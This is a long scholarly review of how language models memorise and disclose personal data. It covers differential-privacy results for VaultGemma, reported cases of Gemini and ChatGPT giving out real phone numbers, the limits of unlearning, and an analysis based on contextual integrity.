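Diwan and colleagues tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages from an existing extraction benchmark. They say each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, about 30 per cent less than Llama 3.2 1B (10.7 per cent) and Gemma 2 2B (10.9 per cent), which were trained without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8 per cent. Diwan and colleagues also asked for the contact details of people with common names. Two of 200 answers matched real people, but they acknowledge that this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation.

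It is uncertain how often the benchmark passages appeared in VaultGemma's training data. Al Sahili and colleagues describe passages from the same benchmark as occurring only once in the Pile, but Google used its own unpublished collection. In one completion, VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 random-looking characters that identifies a file, and produced the second half. There are about 10²⁴ possible second halves, too many for this to have been a guess. If the hash had been in only one training sequence, the guarantee would have limited the chance of this completion to about one in nine billion. Unless Google made a mistake in its implementation, the hash was almost certainly in several sequences.

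The group rule describes the worst case, and private training can also protect repeated details much better than the rule guarantees. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four small models on data that included 800 email addresses and phone numbers with between 1 and 50 copies each, then gave each model the text that came before an item. After ordinary training, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B reproduced at least half of the items that had ten copies. Shrinking large changes without adding noise raised this threshold to 50 copies for Llama and 20 for Gemma 2. With full differential privacy at ε = 5, none of the four models reproduced any item, even those with 50 copies, for which the group rule gives no meaningful limit. Only 80 items had 50 copies, and a better attack might have recovered some of them. The text that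 VaultGemma did reproduce may have had many more than 50 copies, since its training data contained 13 trillion tokens.

Ramesh and colleagues studied the same effect with facts that nobody would want to hide, training GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts such as the capitals of fictional places. Without privacy protection, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none even at that frequency. They also had VaultGemma write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics. An automatic check found that, on average, 39.5 per cent of the claims in these articles were correct, compared with 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3 1B, its closest counterpart without privacy protection.

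The noise added in private training hides rare scientific facts as well as rare phone numbers, so a privately trained model is useful only if it still learns frequently repeated facts. In effect, frequency determines what the model can learn. This works well for facts such as the names of capital cities, but the training procedure cannot distinguish a widely known fact from an address that dozens of people have posted without permission.

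Google appears not to have released a successor to VaultGemma. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software library Google used to train VaultGemma, still gives that model as its example of pre-training with differential privacy. It also reports that Google has used differential privacy to fine-tune models with several billion weights.

### Copies made by the crawler and copies on the web

A training set can contain many copies of a phone number for two reasons. The same page may appear repeatedly, either because the crawler, the program that collects web pages, saved it under slightly different addresses or because the developer sampled it several times, as Google did. Or many different pages may contain the number. A model can memorise the number in both cases, but they differ under the membership-based definition, which compares what the model reveals with what it would have learned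 from another training set from a similar source.

Suppose that each page has a 0.1 probability of entering a crawl, independently of the others. A number on one page then appears in a fresh crawl 10 per cent of the time. A number on fifty pages is missing only if the crawler misses all fifty, so it appears with probability

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model can recite a number whenever it was in the crawl. If the number is on only one page, hearing it from the model raises the probability that the crawl included that page from 10 to 100 per cent, which is a real disclosure about the training set. If the number is on fifty pages, the probability that the crawl included it rises only from 99.5 to 100 per cent. A model trained on a different crawl would almost certainly have recited the number too, so hearing it reveals very little about this model's training set in particular.

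The membership inference game would miss this number for a similar reason. If the challenger gives the attacker one of the fifty pages, the model will predict the number easily whether or not that page was in its training set, because it learned the number from other pages. An attacker who looks only at the number can only guess whether the page was in the training set. The test could therefore show almost no leakage from a model that gives the number to anyone who asks.

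A model needs more than one copy to memorise most details, and a phone number on fifty pages would have only about five copies in such a crawl. But the argument also applies to phone numbers on more pages. A number on 500 pages would have about fifty copies in an average crawl and rarely fewer than 35, so most models trained on such crawls would have a similar chance of memorising it. Models are more likely to memorise a number that appears on more pages, but reciting it reveals less about any particular training set. The average-case form of the membership-based definition may therefore miss the content that models are most likely to memorise.

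The assumption that pages enter a crawl independently matters a great deal. If all fifty pages are posts on one forum, and crawlers collect either the whole forum or none of it, a fresh crawl includes the number only 10 per cent of the time, the same as if it were on one page. So a number repeated in signatures on one forum is particular to the training set, unlike one listed in fifty unrelated directories.

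One could fix the definition by replacing the fresh crawl in the comparison with a training set that contains nothing about the person. Reciting a number that appears on fifty pages would then count as a leak, because a model trained without those pages could not recite it. This seems closer to what people want from privacy, but it makes everything written about one person the privacy unit, and nobody can reliably assemble that from the web.

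### Testing the warning about repeated data

In their warning about repeated data, Lee and colleagues refer to examples that "happened to be repeated multiple times". This wording suggests accidental copies, which the warning fits well. If a crawler saves an obscure page fifty times by mistake, another crawl would probably not repeat the mistake, so a model that reproduces the page reveals something particular to its training set.

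Most of the repetition that Lee and colleagues describe was no accident, however. It came from sources such as licences, automatic replies, pages that a program generated from a template, and news stories that appear on many sites. A fresh crawl would contain much of the same material. Their figures for C4's validation set, a smaller sample that developers hold back for testing, support this. The much-repeated sentence about wedding designs also occurs 61 times there, in about the same share of documents as in the training set. About 4.6 per cent of C4's validation documents, and 14.4 per cent of those in the news collection, have a near-copy in the corresponding training set. By the paper's own definition, a model that recites the wedding sentence therefore reveals nothing particular to its training set, although the paper counts such text as memorised.

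The same applies to Lee and colleagues' example of public personal data that turns up in a surprising context. Their definition can explain the harm if the data is on one obscure page. If it is on fifty unrelated pages, the definition implies that the model has revealed almost nothing, so only the surprising context can explain why the person might object. Their practical advice works better here than their definition, because removing copies makes memorisation less likely wherever the copies came from and reduces the number of records that a differential privacy guarantee has to cover.

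A plumber might list her phone number in fifty online directories to attract customers, while strangers might post another woman's number on fifty websites to harass her. The value of k, the group rule and the comparison with a fresh crawl depend only on the number of copies and how they are spread across the web, so they produce the same result for both women.

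## When chatbots give out personal details that were already online

People usually discover that a chatbot is giving out their phone number when strangers start calling. The chatbot's answer looks the same to the caller whether it memorised the number in training, copied it from a web page it had just found, or attached somebody's real number to the wrong name. In several of the recorded cases, the cause is still unknown.

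### The cases reported in May 2026

On 13 May 2026 the journalist Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. A software developer in Israel started getting customer-service calls because Gemini, Google's chatbot, was giving out his number. A University of Washington researcher also got a colleague's mobile number from Gemini. Part of the report draws on work by Yael Eiger, a PhD student at the university, with Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, on how people can use chatbots to find personal information. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), a short notice about the report, describes this research as ongoing, so the cases are examples and don't yet show how often this happens.

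Gemini had evidently attached the developer's number to a business that wasn't his, but the mistake doesn't show where it got the number. Gemini is very unlikely to have guessed the colleague's mobile number correctly, so it had either memorised the number or found it by searching, though the answer alone doesn't show which.

In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026), a journalist at the technology site Gizmodo, describes asking five chatbots for his phone number. ChatGPT gave one that he had used for many years before moving to Australia, followed by an old address. Both were in a PDF of a freedom-of-information request that he had sent to a US government agency in 2016, and he thinks ChatGPT took them from there. His experience suggests that the details came from live search, though he says many people assume such numbers come from training data. When he asked for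 another number in California, ChatGPT gave him the number of a different Matt Novak, who lives in the Los Angeles area. That man had no part in the conversation and would not have known why a stranger was calling him.

### The engineer and the pharmacies

A longer-running case became public on 20 November 2026, when the Spanish newspaper El País reported it and La Nación in Argentina reprinted the story. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono*, describes how a 39-year-old Spanish engineer called Fernando received at least eight calls and messages meant for businesses between August and October. The first came from a woman seeking a refund from an online pharmacy. She sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Others contacted him about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes in Toledo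 and car cleaning. The mistakes he could trace usually came from Gemini Flash, but a Russian man looking for work as a cook had got the number from ChatGPT.

Nobody has established why the chatbots gave out this number. Fernando has had it since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a company. Elia's *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (2026) reports two specialists' explanations. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks the chatbots may be retrieving a number that some web pages link to businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may have generated it without any such record. Google also told El País that a hallucination (an invented answer) was a possible cause, and an ordinary Google search for the number found nothing, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's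 personal phone number* (2026).

Pure chance can't explain the repetition. A Spanish mobile number has nine digits and usually starts with 6, which leaves 100 million possibilities. If a model generated the other eight digits at random, a million invented numbers would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including Fernando's. Hernández-Orallo says that models don't generate digits evenly, so some sequences come up far more often than others. This could explain why one model keeps producing the same number, but it is a less natural explanation for two models from different companies doing so, unless similar training data gave them similar biases.

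An old listing would explain why both chatbots gave the number. The failed search doesn't rule this out, because a page can disappear from the web after a model has memorised it. But one company's listing would not explain why the number was linked to a pharmacy, a restaurant and a bicycle shop. A single firm may once have run websites for many small businesses, but nobody has identified one. The evidence suggests that the chatbots mistakenly linked a real number to unrelated businesses, but it doesn't show whether the number came from memorised text.

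The mistake also exposed other people's information. One woman, who thought she was writing to a clinic, sent Fernando a long message asking the price of a gynecological laser treatment, and WhatsApp showed him her name and photograph. A test for memorised text would not detect this disclosure, because she supplied the information herself.

### Other cases since 2023

In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that a deployed chatbot can repeat memorised personal details. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, they describe an attack that made ChatGPT output long stretches of text, which they compared with a large collection of web data. Of the outputs they checked for personal details, 16.9 per cent contained memorised ones. That figure comes from a deliberate attack, so it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

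*Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* (Rueda, 2026) quotes Petrini on two other kinds of case. In one, Meta's assistant in WhatsApp gave out a private individual's number instead of a company's. This matches an incident the Guardian reported in June 2025, in which a rail passenger had asked for a train operator's helpline. Meta said the number it gave out was publicly available and began with the same five digits as the helpline, which suggests that the assistant mistakenly combined the two. In the other, Google's AI summaries accurately repeated false customer-service numbers that scammers had planted online.

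Wrongly combining details about different people can do much more damage than a misdirected call. In August 2026 a German doctor learned that Google's AI search mode was telling people he had sexually harassed his secretary and received a suspended prison sentence. Fabbretti (2026), in *La IA de Google acusó a un médico de un delito*, reports that another person had committed the offence and that a German court held Google responsible for the answer. A filter that checked each detail against public sources might have allowed the answer, because each detail was true of someone.

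### Why the cause matters for the remedy

For Fernando, the phone rings in the same way whatever the cause. The cause determines what he can do about it.

Taking down a web page stops live searches from finding a number but doesn't remove it from a model's weights. Novak could ask the website's owner to take down or redact the PDF, which would help with ordinary search engines and every chatbot that relies on the page. If the number is in the weights, the company has to block it in the chatbot's answers, change the weights or train a new model.

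An invented link is harder still to fix, because there may be no web page or training document to delete. One possible remedy is to give the chatbot better information about the business. If Gemini had looked up the pharmacy's contact page, it could have given the number listed there instead of Fernando's. But this would have to work for every business a chatbot might link to his number, and he can't know in advance which ones those are.

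Blocking the number in a chatbot's answers works whatever caused the chatbot to give it out. Fernando would still have to make separate requests to Google, OpenAI and any other company whose chatbot makes the same mistake.

### What developers' own tests measure

Google reports how often its models repeat training text, and whether the repeated text contains personal details. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it sampled over 700,000 training documents and checked how often the model would continue them with the original text. It then scanned the outputs it had classed as memorised with a program that detects personal information, which found none for the Gemini 2 family. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar test of Google's open models, with the same result. The Gemma 3 models memorised long passages at a much lower rate than earlier models, and the smallest, with one billion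 weights, memorised less than the larger ones.

These are the best published figures from a large developer, and they suggest that word-for-word repetition of a randomly chosen person's details is rare. Google says the program uses broad rules and probably flags too much, which makes a count of zero more convincing. But zero in a sample is not zero overall. If a share p of all training documents would lead the model to reveal personal details, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 700,000 is

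(1 − p)⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰

If one document in 250,000 contained details the model would repeat, Google's test would still have had about a 6 per cent chance of finding none. In a training collection of a billion documents, that rate would mean 4,000 such documents. A random sample also contains mostly text that occurs only once, an objection that Diwan and colleagues raised against the similar test of VaultGemma.

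Google's test also differs from ordinary chatbot use because it prompted models with the exact text that came before a passage in training, whereas somebody who asks for a colleague's number usually supplies only a name. A model could answer that request correctly without reproducing a long passage from any document. In Luo and colleagues' tests, names worked even less well than the preceding text, so Google's method doesn't necessarily understate the risk. But the method can't detect a number that the model attaches to the wrong pharmacy, or one that a chatbot finds through a search tool.

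Rates for chatbots with search are harder to obtain because someone has to check each answer against the facts about a real person. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) tested AI agents that compile profiles of people from the web. Human reviewers checked every fact the agents gave about 30 consenting first authors from a computer science conference. The study recorded how much the models found and how often they refused. The researchers chose academics, whom they describe as a "worst-case" group, because a lot of reliable information about them is public. The results probably overstate what an agent can find about someone with little online presence, and they don't measure how often ordinary users ask for such information.

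### Refusals and filters

A developer's rules partly determine whether its chatbot discloses a detail. In Novak's test, ChatGPT gave out his old number, while Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused to give him one. Grok, Claude and Perplexity still refused when he pressed them.

The chatbots' refusals did not follow a consistent idea of what is private. Perplexity withheld Novak's phone number but gave his username on the messaging service Signal. Gemini offered his email addresses, which he had published on purpose, and correctly named him as the owner of a phone number he gives out freely. The other four chatbots refused to identify the number's owner. Perplexity displayed his email address as "email protected", possibly because of a privacy filter. However, many websites show automated visitors the same words in place of an address, so Perplexity may have copied a page that was already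 masked.

Gemini's refusal is hard to reconcile with Guo's report from the same month that Gemini gave a researcher a colleague's number. Novak tried a few requests about one fairly well-known journalist, and a chatbot's answers can vary with the wording, the version and chance. His results are good evidence that the products differed, but they only weakly suggest that any of them would protect someone else's details.

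Fernando would not have been helped even if the chatbot had always refused requests for private individuals' numbers, because the woman with the late order asked for a pharmacy's number. That is a harmless request that a useful chatbot should answer, and the problem was in the answer it gave.

An output filter checks the answer before the user receives it. It can recognise a phone number from its format, but Fernando's number has the same format as a pharmacy's. If the filter blocked every phone number, the chatbot could no longer give users a shop's number. A company could instead keep a list of numbers that its chatbot must never display, and remove spaces and country codes before checking each answer against the list. This would protect people who had complained, but only after strangers had started calling them. The company would also have to store their numbers and check that people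 asked to block only their own.

### What people can obtain from a removal request

The published accounts contain little about what people get when they complain. Petrini says EU data protection law allows Fernando to ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number, and Rueda adds that he can complain to the Spanish data protection agency. According to Radar Digital, the original report doesn't say whether he has made such a request. Google said the cause may have been a hallucination, which explains very little and doesn't commit the company to blocking the number. The German doctor obtained a court ruling, but few people would go to court over misdirected calls.

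Staufer (2025) points out in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that a company that receives a request must first find out what its model has memorised about the person. Staufer proposes describing personal data in a model as a set of associations (h, p, v), where h is a person, p is a property and v is its value, such as (Maria Rossi, phone number, 0123 456 789). An association counts if the model has learned it well enough for someone to recover it. Looking for associations is more useful than searching for a particular sentence, because a model may state the same fact in different words.

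Staufer's approach suits someone whose name leads a chatbot to their number. It would probably miss Fernando, because the chatbots linked his number to a pharmacy and nobody reports that they linked it to him. A company that searched for associations with his name could find nothing and close the request. It would need to search for his number and check which names the model connects with it.

The company may also argue that the model contains no personal data to delete. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) describes a discussion paper in which Hamburg's data protection commissioner took this view. On that view, a person's rights could apply to the training data but not to the trained model.

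### Why a model can't easily forget one sentence

A developer could remove a sentence's influence on a model by retraining the model without it, but a full training run is far too expensive to repeat for every removal request. Researchers have therefore developed machine unlearning methods, which are meant to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the sentence. Other methods leave the information in the model and are meant to keep it out of the model's output.

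Neither method can target a sentence precisely, because training on one sentence changes many weights that the model also uses for other text. A weak correction may leave enough of the sentence for the model to reproduce it, while a strong one can damage unrelated abilities.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) tests a gate that corrects the model at only some tokens, using invented customer records that each contain a name, an email address, a phone number and an account number. Without the gate, and with three copies of each record in the training data, the model reproduced the full record in 77 to 79 per cent of cases, and the wording of the request made little difference. Strong suppression worked on these records, but the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 61 to 22 per cent. With eight copies of each record, one version of the method still left 84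 per cent of the full records and every email address recoverable. The mathematics test shared some problems with the data the researchers had used to tune the method, so it was not fully independent.

These were small, artificial collections of records, and better methods may do less damage. But the result is discouraging for people whose number appears on many pages. They are the most likely to need help, because models memorise such numbers more easily, and the numbers are also harder to suppress.

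It is also difficult to confirm that a detail has been removed from a model. Even if a hundred requests no longer produce a number, a different request might, or the number might reappear later, like the passages that Duan and colleagues studied. Removing one person's details can also expose someone else's, as it did in Borkar and colleagues' experiments.

Completely erasing a personal detail from a model's weights would not stop a chatbot from finding it online. If Novak's old number were in a model's weights and OpenAI managed to erase it, ChatGPT could still search the web, find the number in the 2016 PDF and repeat it.

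## Why public data can still carry an expectation of privacy

Matt Novak's old phone number was already on the open web when ChatGPT repeated it. The two definitions examined so far don't easily explain what could be wrong with that. The membership-based definition gives little weight to a detail that many unrelated pages repeat, and a list of sensitive data treats every phone number alike. Under contextual integrity, the third definition, privacy depends on where the information came from, who receives it and on what terms.

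### Privacy as appropriate flow

Helen Nissenbaum set out a theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public. Older theories could not easily explain why closed-circuit television is objectionable, for example, because a street camera records only what passers-by can already see.

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information from one party to another. A flow is appropriate if it follows the legitimate norms of its context, an area of social life with its own roles and purposes, such as healthcare, education or friendship. Many of these norms are unwritten. For example, people don't ask colleagues what they earn, and they are angry if a friend passes on the details of their troubled marriage. But tenants tell landlords about their finances without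 losing any privacy. Nissenbaum stresses in *Privacy in Context* (2010) that a right to privacy in this sense is neither a right to secrecy nor a right to control information about oneself.

A fully stated norm has five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence, with consent, for payment or because the law requires it

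Changing any one of the five parameters can turn an appropriate flow of information into a breach. If a patient tells her doctor in confidence that she is depressed and the doctor tells her employer, the subject and the information are the same, but the recipient is wrong. The street camera changes the transmission principle, because people in a street can normally see who is looking at them. Nissenbaum compares all five parameters before and after a change. She rejects the "public is public" defence, which some people use to argue that putting court records online changes nothing because anyone could always read them at the courthouse.

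She also argues that a question about privacy is ambiguous if it leaves out a parameter. Whether it is all right to pass on a phone number depends on whose it is, who wants it and why. In *Measuring Privacy*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2015) found that people judge information as more or less sensitive depending on the context and the use, which is a problem for any fixed list of sensitive data.

A flow of information that breaches an established norm is suspect, but it may still be justified. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms because she thinks they usually reflect a compromise between many interests. She compares the old flow with the new one in three respects: who gains and who loses, what happens to values such as free speech and fairness, and how well each flow serves the purposes of the setting. For example, patients who fear that their employers will learn about their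 health may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of healthcare. The same reasoning can support disclosure against a patient's wishes, for instance to officials trying to contain an infectious disease.

### The developer's details before and after

Brown and colleagues use the developer from the GPT-2 study as an example of someone whose details are public "but in a well defined context". They describe the details as contact information the developer had posted on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The table compares that flow of information with the one GPT-2 created.

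| Parameter | On the project's page | In GPT-2's output |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The developer | The developer |
| Sender | The developer | Whoever runs the model |
| Recipient | People interested in the software | Anyone who uses the model, for any reason |
| Type of information | Name, address, email, phone and fax numbers | The same |
| Transmission principle | For contact about the project, for as long as the developer leaves it up | No terms, and no way for the developer to withdraw it |

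Anyone could also open the GitHub page, so the change of recipient is not clear-cut. The terms on which the details were shared have changed more. People list contact details so that others can get in touch about the software, and they can edit the listing. GPT-2 produced the details for someone who had no business with the project, in response to little more than a repeated place name.

"For contact about the project" limits how the information may be used, but Nissenbaum's theory has no separate parameter for use. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to add one, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. For now, limits on use have to count as part of the transmission principle.

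The new flow also does badly in Nissenbaum's three further comparisons. Someone who types in a place name gains nothing from a stranger's fax number, while the developer risks nuisance calls or worse. Software projects depend on people who are willing to publish a contact address, and fewer may do so if the address can turn up anywhere. Similarly, according to the University of Washington's *How public should public records be* (2012), online access to records such as campaign contributions may make some people less willing to take part in public activities.

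Suppose instead that a user has found a security flaw in the software and asks the model whom to tell. The model might output the same memorised details, but to someone the developer would want to hear from. This output is not a breach under contextual integrity, although it is the same leak as the earlier one under the membership-based definition.

### Publicly available and intended for the public

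Brown and colleagues argue that publicly accessible text was not necessarily intended for the public. A reader can easily check whether a page is accessible by opening it, but whether it was meant for the public depends on who published it and why, which the page may not show.

Doxing is the clearest case. A post that gives a woman's address so that strangers will harass her is as accessible as an encyclopedia article, but she didn't publish it. The post broke the norms under which she had shared her address with her friends and her bank. A model that repeats the address extends the breach to new people, who may not know how it got online.

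Leaked and subpoenaed emails can still carry an expectation of privacy, because their writers meant them for particular people. A good reason for publishing some of them doesn't justify publishing everything in them. The public had an interest in how Enron collapsed, but not in the Social Security number that one employee sent a colleague on his wife's behalf.

Deleted posts are a harder case, because someone who writes publicly about a divorce and removes the post a year later did choose to publish it. If a developer trained a model on the post before it was removed, the model becomes what Brown and colleagues call an inadvertent archive. Deleting a post doesn't oblige everyone to forget it, and web archives keep old pages on purpose. But an archive shows when it saved a page and can take the copy down, while a model may state the same facts as if they were current. People also make posts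 public by accident, and a model trained on those posts before they notice keeps whatever it memorised.

The subject's intention doesn't settle every case. A politician may wish that nobody could look up an embarrassing vote, but Nissenbaum considers voters' access to it appropriate. "Intended for the public" is a useful shorthand for ordinary people's posts, but whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting.

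### The argument in four premises

Lee and colleagues state that public personal data can carry an expectation of privacy, but they don't argue for it. Contextual integrity supplies an argument:

1. People share personal details under norms that belong to a particular setting, even on pages that anyone can open.
2. A model trained on those pages does not reliably keep the norms together with the text.
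3. When the model repeats the details, it can therefore create a flow that the norms did not allow.
4. Such a flow is a privacy wrong, even if the details were never secret.

The conclusion is only that repeating public details can be a breach. Each premise has its critics.

### What people expect of public posts

A company could reply to premise 1 that the setting is the open web, where everybody knows that strangers can read and copy. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) treats this sort of dispute as a basic weakness of the theory, because the people involved in a flow of information may describe its setting in different but accurate ways. Nissenbaum has compared using a search engine to doing research in a public library, where reading records are confidential. Diamantis recalls that his local library asked for his driving licence before issuing a card, so by the same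 comparison Google could demand identification before every search.

Surveys can help show which description ordinary people would accept. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked whether companies should be allowed to train AI on public data without explicit consent. Among 212 members of the public, 90 per cent were against and 4 per cent in favour. Among 76 AI researchers and developers, 64 per cent were against and 31 per cent in favour, so the respondents who work on AI were much more likely to see public text as free to use. The respondents were volunteers, recruited partly through university email lists and social media, so they don't represent any country's population. Loakman and Lin also treat the question as one about copyright, and people can object on those grounds without being concerned about privacy. For example, a novelist might object to unpaid use of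 a book that reveals nothing about her.

After Meta began training AI on Europeans' data, the privacy campaign group noyb commissioned a Gallup Institute poll of 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7 per cent wanted Meta to use their personal data, and 27 per cent had not heard of the plan (noyb, *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data*, 2025). noyb was considering a class action against Meta at the time. The poll also asked whether users wanted Meta to use their data, so those who did not say yes may have been indifferent rather than opposed.

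In *Surrendering to Powerlesness*, Gómez Ortega, Morales Ornelas and Genç (2025) interviewed 20 Latin American Instagram users, half of them living in Europe. They discussed up to ten scenarios with each participant, based on contextual integrity and the participants' own posts. Sixteen had known nothing about how Meta processes personal data. People with public accounts were comfortable with strangers seeing their posts, but not necessarily with Meta training a model on them. One said, "I feel violated, I feel abused, although my profile is public". Participants mostly accepted the use of landscapes, pets, stock comments such as "congratulations" and photos in which nobody was recognisable. One refused to allow the use of a family photo because nobody had asked her mother and grandparents. Some also objected to Meta using posts from many years earlier.

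Vignette studies, which vary the details of short invented scenarios, can better separate these influences. Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton, in *Measuring Americans' Comfort With Research Uses of Their Social Media Data*, found that Facebook users' comfort depended on the researchers' field, the type of content, the purpose and whether people were aware of the collection. *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024) cites an earlier study in which many participants said researchers should not use tweets without explicit consent. Both findings concern academic research, which people may judge differently from commercial AI. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) applies contextual integrity to chatbots, but chatbot conversations aren't public.

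The evidence supports premise 1 fairly well, since many people don't regard a public page as permission for every use. It is less informative about memorised text, because the questions were about training on posts, not about models repeating them. Someone might accept training on public posts but be furious if a chatbot gave out their address, or object to unpaid training but not care what the model memorises.

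### Whether expectations disappear once people know

Expectations can change, which could make the theory circular. If companies train on public posts for long enough, people will know about it and won't be surprised when a model repeats one. The practice would then pass a test based on expectations merely because the companies had kept doing it.

Diamantis quotes Nissenbaum's own remark that her framework appears to provide "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice" that people come to accept as normal. He predicts that if courts adopted the framework, norms would shift only towards less privacy. A company can slightly alter a practice that a judge wrongly forbids and try again, but people get used to a practice that a judge wrongly allows, and it becomes the norm against which judges measure the next one.

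Public data can still carry an expectation of privacy partly because "expect" can mean either to predict something or to be entitled to it. A cyclist who leaves a bicycle unlocked may expect somebody to steal it, but that doesn't give the thief a right to it. The interviews by Gómez Ortega and colleagues show the difference. When participants learned what Meta was doing, many became resigned to it, and one described knowing the rules, disliking them and having to accept them. In the German poll, nearly three-quarters of users had heard of Meta's plan, yet hardly any wanted it. So far, knowing about the practice seems to have changed what people predict much more than what they approve of. The rules aren't settled either, since the *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), from the EU's data protection board (EDPB), were open for comment until 30 October.

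Nissenbaum's definition also requires the norms to be legitimate. A practice can fail her three comparisons even if everybody has got used to it. She concedes that some norms may have lasted only because they suit powerful people, and hopes the comparisons will expose such norms.

This avoids the circularity, but somebody then has to weigh freedom, fairness, efficiency and many other values, which the theory doesn't rank. Diamantis argues that such open-ended standards favour whoever can afford the best lawyers, though he does not claim that any rival theory would do better. His argument is a good reason not to write contextual integrity into law as it stands, but the developer may still have a valid complaint.

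### What training leaves behind

Premise 2 needs some care because a page's text often includes part of its setting. A model that trains on a phone number may also train on the words "for bug reports" next to it. But no reader could tell from the text that a post was public by mistake, that its author later deleted it, or that the person who posted an address was a stalker.

Brown and colleagues wrote in 2022 that language models could not judge context well enough to protect privacy. Developers have since trained chatbots to refuse some requests. This restores some of the missing privacy norms when the model answers, but Novak found that it does not do so very consistently.

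Many researchers now use Nissenbaum's theory to test how well models handle private information. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, welcome this interest but argue that the existing work departs from the theory's basic tenets, which could lead to wrong conclusions and badly designed protections. They also warn that a model's answers can depend on the wording of the prompt or the order of the options. Nissenbaum's theory requires all five parameters, so a test that leaves some out may mislead. For example, if researchers ask a model only how sensitive a phone number is, a good score shows that its answers match a list of sensitive data, but not that it would give the number out only when appropriate.

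A similar criticism applies to the papers that first raised the problem of public data. Lee and colleagues' example depends on the data appearing in a "surprising" context. Breaches often surprise people, but a harmless flow of information can too, and a flow can be wrong even when it is familiar. Brown and colleagues are stricter than Nissenbaum. They want a guarantee that a person's data can never appear outside the context where they originally expected it, whereas she would allow a new flow if it served people and the purposes of the setting better.

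### How a model differs from a search engine

The most common objection is to premise 3. Anyone could have found the developer's details with a web search, and few people think a search engine wrongs everyone whose details it can find.

The objection sometimes succeeds. If a user asks for somebody's number and a chatbot copies it from the first page a search engine would have listed, the information flows through the chatbot in almost the same way as it would through the search engine. If one flow is acceptable, it is hard to see what is wrong with the other.

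Unlike memorised text, a search result links to a page where the reader can see that the number is for questions about software, and it eventually disappears after the owner takes the page down. A search engine also normally shows a person's details to someone looking for that person or project, whereas GPT-2 produced them without any such request. These differences matter most when the page is gone or the user wanted something else, and very little when the details are still easy to find.

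New tools can also uncover details that were only technically public. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes how ChatGPT's "deep research" feature found the name of somebody's cat in a comment inside a web page's code, which visitors would not normally see. Websites often ask for a pet's name as a security check when people forget their passwords.

Nissenbaum argues that a data broker isn't entitled to record the contents of every shopper's trolley just because other customers can see them. *The Great Scrape*, an article in the California Law Review, accepts that automated copying makes web search, archives and valuable research possible, but argues that copying for AI can be objectionable and even harmful.

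Some evidence suggests that people react badly when software gathers facts that were already public. *Profiling for Pennies* analyses comments on a popular social media post about AI search tools that had assembled information on students. The students' names and schools were often public already, but many commenters felt helpless, and the combined information led to targeted doxing. People who comment on a viral post aren't typical, and the researchers used a language model to help sort the comments. The tools also searched the live web, so the case supports the general point about new flows of information but doesn't show that memorisation caused one.

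### Public figures and rare disclosures

Premise 4 may seem to prevent a model from repeating facts that the public benefits from knowing, such as a minister's voting record or a company director's conviction for fraud.

Under contextual integrity, whether information about a person should circulate depends partly on that person's role. Politicians answer to voters, so their votes should circulate, but their children's school reports need not. Role also limits how far an ordinary person's brief publicity extends. Someone who once maintained a small piece of software is a contact for that software, but this does not make them a public figure.

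Some established norms protect the wrong people, so breaking a norm is not always a privacy wrong. Suppose the surgeons at a hospital have an understanding that nobody mentions a dangerous colleague. A nurse who tells the patients breaks that norm, but does nothing wrong by Nissenbaum's three comparisons. A flow of information that breaks the norms of its setting is therefore a privacy wrong unless it is better than the established flow on those comparisons. Disclosing the developer's fax number clearly doesn't qualify for this exception.

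Tests of GPT-2 and Gemini suggest that models rarely disclose such details. This rarity limits the total harm, but it doesn't change whether a particular disclosure wrongs the person concerned. A hospital that almost never sends test results to the wrong address still owes the patient an apology when it does.

Rarity matters when deciding what to work on, and Mireshghallah and Li think researchers have chosen badly. They examined 1,322 papers on privacy in AI from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and report that 92 per cent were about memorised training data or cryptographic protection for users' conversations. Less than 8 per cent dealt with models that infer private facts from harmless ones, agents that leak what they have access to, or tools that gather scattered details about one person.

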